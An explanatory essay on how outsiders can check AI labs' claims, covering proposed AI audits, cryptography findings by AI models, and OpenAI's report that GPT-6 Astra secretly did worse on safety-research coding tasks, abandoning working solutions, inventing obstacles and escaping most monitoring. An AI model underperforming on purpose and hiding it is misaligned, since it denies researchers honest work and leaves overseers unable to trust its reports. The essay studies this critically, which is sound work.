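Brundage and colleagues want to turn these one-off invitations into regular audits. They argue that AI companies get less rigorous outside scrutiny than food suppliers, makers of consumer products or companies that publish financial accounts. Full transparency would not solve the problem, because some details should stay secret and others are hard to understand without an expert. Companies in other industries already show confidential records to auditors, who publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

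An AI auditor would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and the way it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which reviewers rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors would see more and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet technically possible. Readers of today's reviews therefore have to allow for the lab having misled the reviewers.

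The proposal would remove several of the limits that METR worked under. Auditors could choose their own methods and widen the scope when they found something unexpected. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and standard terms would stop them from choosing an auditor for leniency. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would oversee them, as one already does for the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

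An audit can go out of date as quickly as a benchmark score. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding so that it lapses when the system changes, and combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring. Auditing the company as well as the model also helps, because a company's security rules and chain of command change more slowly than its products.

Some of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in it. They also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. The case for audits is strongest when publication would be dangerous. Auditing a harmless benchmark would cost more than publishing its prompts and would tell outsiders less.

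### GPT-6 Astra's work on safety research

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

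OpenAI's account contains several claims, and an outsider would need different evidence to check each one.

| Claim | What an outsider would need | Least access required |
|---|---|---|
| Astra does worse when the work is called safety research | New pairs of tasks and ordinary access to Astra | Public |
| The scores were about 10% and 16% | OpenAI's tasks, both sets of instructions, the grading rules and the model settings | Public if OpenAI can release them, otherwise controlled |
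| The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap | The same material and access to Sol | The same |
| The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training | Saved copies of the model from different points in training | Controlled |
| OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour | The monitors, the model's raw reasoning and the records of its work | Controlled |

Anyone with access to Astra could attempt a replication, but it would take a fairly large test. If the items are independent, the standard error of a gap between 10% and 16% is √(0.2244/n), where *n* is the number of items under each label. An observed gap of that size becomes statistically significant at about 240 items per label, but a tester would need about 490 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of six points. The number would be higher if several graded items belong to one task and succeed or fail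 together.

A failed replication would not refute OpenAI's result, because Astra might have doubts only about certain kinds of safety work, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, and an outsider's tasks might not include any. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of those tasks openly. Someone would have to run the original tasks to find out whether OpenAI's measurement was sound.

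OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so its main finding is easier to believe than a reassuring one would be. Its claim about Sol deserves a closer look because it is reassuring and because METR had relied on Sol to analyse the Hugging Face attack. An outside test that found no gap in Sol would support OpenAI's claim if the sample were large enough to detect one.

OpenAI did not find the exact cause. If it later names one, outsiders could examine the training records in a controlled review before OpenAI claims to have fixed the problem. The absence of a gap on the old tasks in a new model would be weaker evidence of a fix, since the model might simply have learned to do well on them.

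### Three disclosures in cryptography

Cryptographers have long had to decide how much to publish about a weakness, because a method that lets experts check a finding can also let criminals use it. AI labs announced three such findings in the second half of 2026 and disclosed very different amounts of detail.

On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found a way to effectively halve HAWK's key strength, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000. Because key strength is counted in bits, an attack that should take 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

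HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the attack. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. They knew the scheme best and had the most reason to defend it, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack was real. The withdrawal doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Publishing the attack put no users at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

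The second disclosure concerned cryptography that people do depend on. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie several quantum-resistant systems. One paper contained a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice system. Lean had checked the proofs, but a bank could not learn from that whether its encryption was safe.

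The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed Anthropic's results in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers hope an attacker will need. The panel found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards, but it expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant systems. The assessment is dated November, no later than the day the papers were published, which suggests that the panel had seen them in advance. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

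This arrangement resembles the Yang–Mills committee's explanation of what OpenAI's proof established, but here other experts could read the papers and dispute the panel's conclusions immediately. The public benefited from the panel's early start without having to take its conclusions on trust.

The third disclosure, on 5 December, was the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, which left outsiders almost nothing to examine. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US quantum-resistant standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch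 to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The agency also saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is much stronger evidence than a company's word, because a government agency has little reason to exaggerate an AI lab's discovery. But the US government had briefed the agency, and outsiders don't know whether the agency's own experts checked the mathematics or relied on that briefing.

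| Finding | What outsiders could examine | What they could establish | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | The attack | That it worked, confirmed when the designers withdrew the scheme | One day |
| Lattice papers | The papers and the Lean proofs | That the theorems were proved, and why the panel thought the US standards had survived | Panel by the day of publication, NIST three days later |
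| Weaknesses announced on 5 December | The companies' statement and the British agency's confirmation | That a government agency considered the discovery valid, but not which algorithms are weak or by how much | Validity within days, the rest unknown |

Under the three levels of disclosure, the HAWK and lattice findings were public. The December finding falls between controlled and restricted, because at least one government saw enough to be convinced but nobody has published what reviewers examined. The rule was written for claims that an AI model is safe, but it also fits the companies' reassurance well. A warning that some encryption is weak can justify action on limited evidence, since replacing it early costs far less than replacing it too late. A bank deciding whether it can wait a year to replace its encryption needs to know that there is no immediate threat, and the public evidence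 for that is the companies' statement and officials' judgement.

Secrecy also left people to guess at the findings. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped their users decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. Even the announcement alone helps attackers a little, because they now know there is something to find.

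If the attacks are practical, the companies could prove more without revealing their methods. An independent body could generate a secret key, publish a matching challenge and ask the companies to break it by a fixed date. Success would show that the attack works, and anyone could check the answer. If the weakness only makes an infeasible attack somewhat faster, the companies could not break a full-sized key, but they could break a series of smaller ones while the body recorded how the time grew with key size. A public challenge would identify the algorithm, so the body would have to keep the test private until the affected systems had been replaced, and publish the results afterwards.
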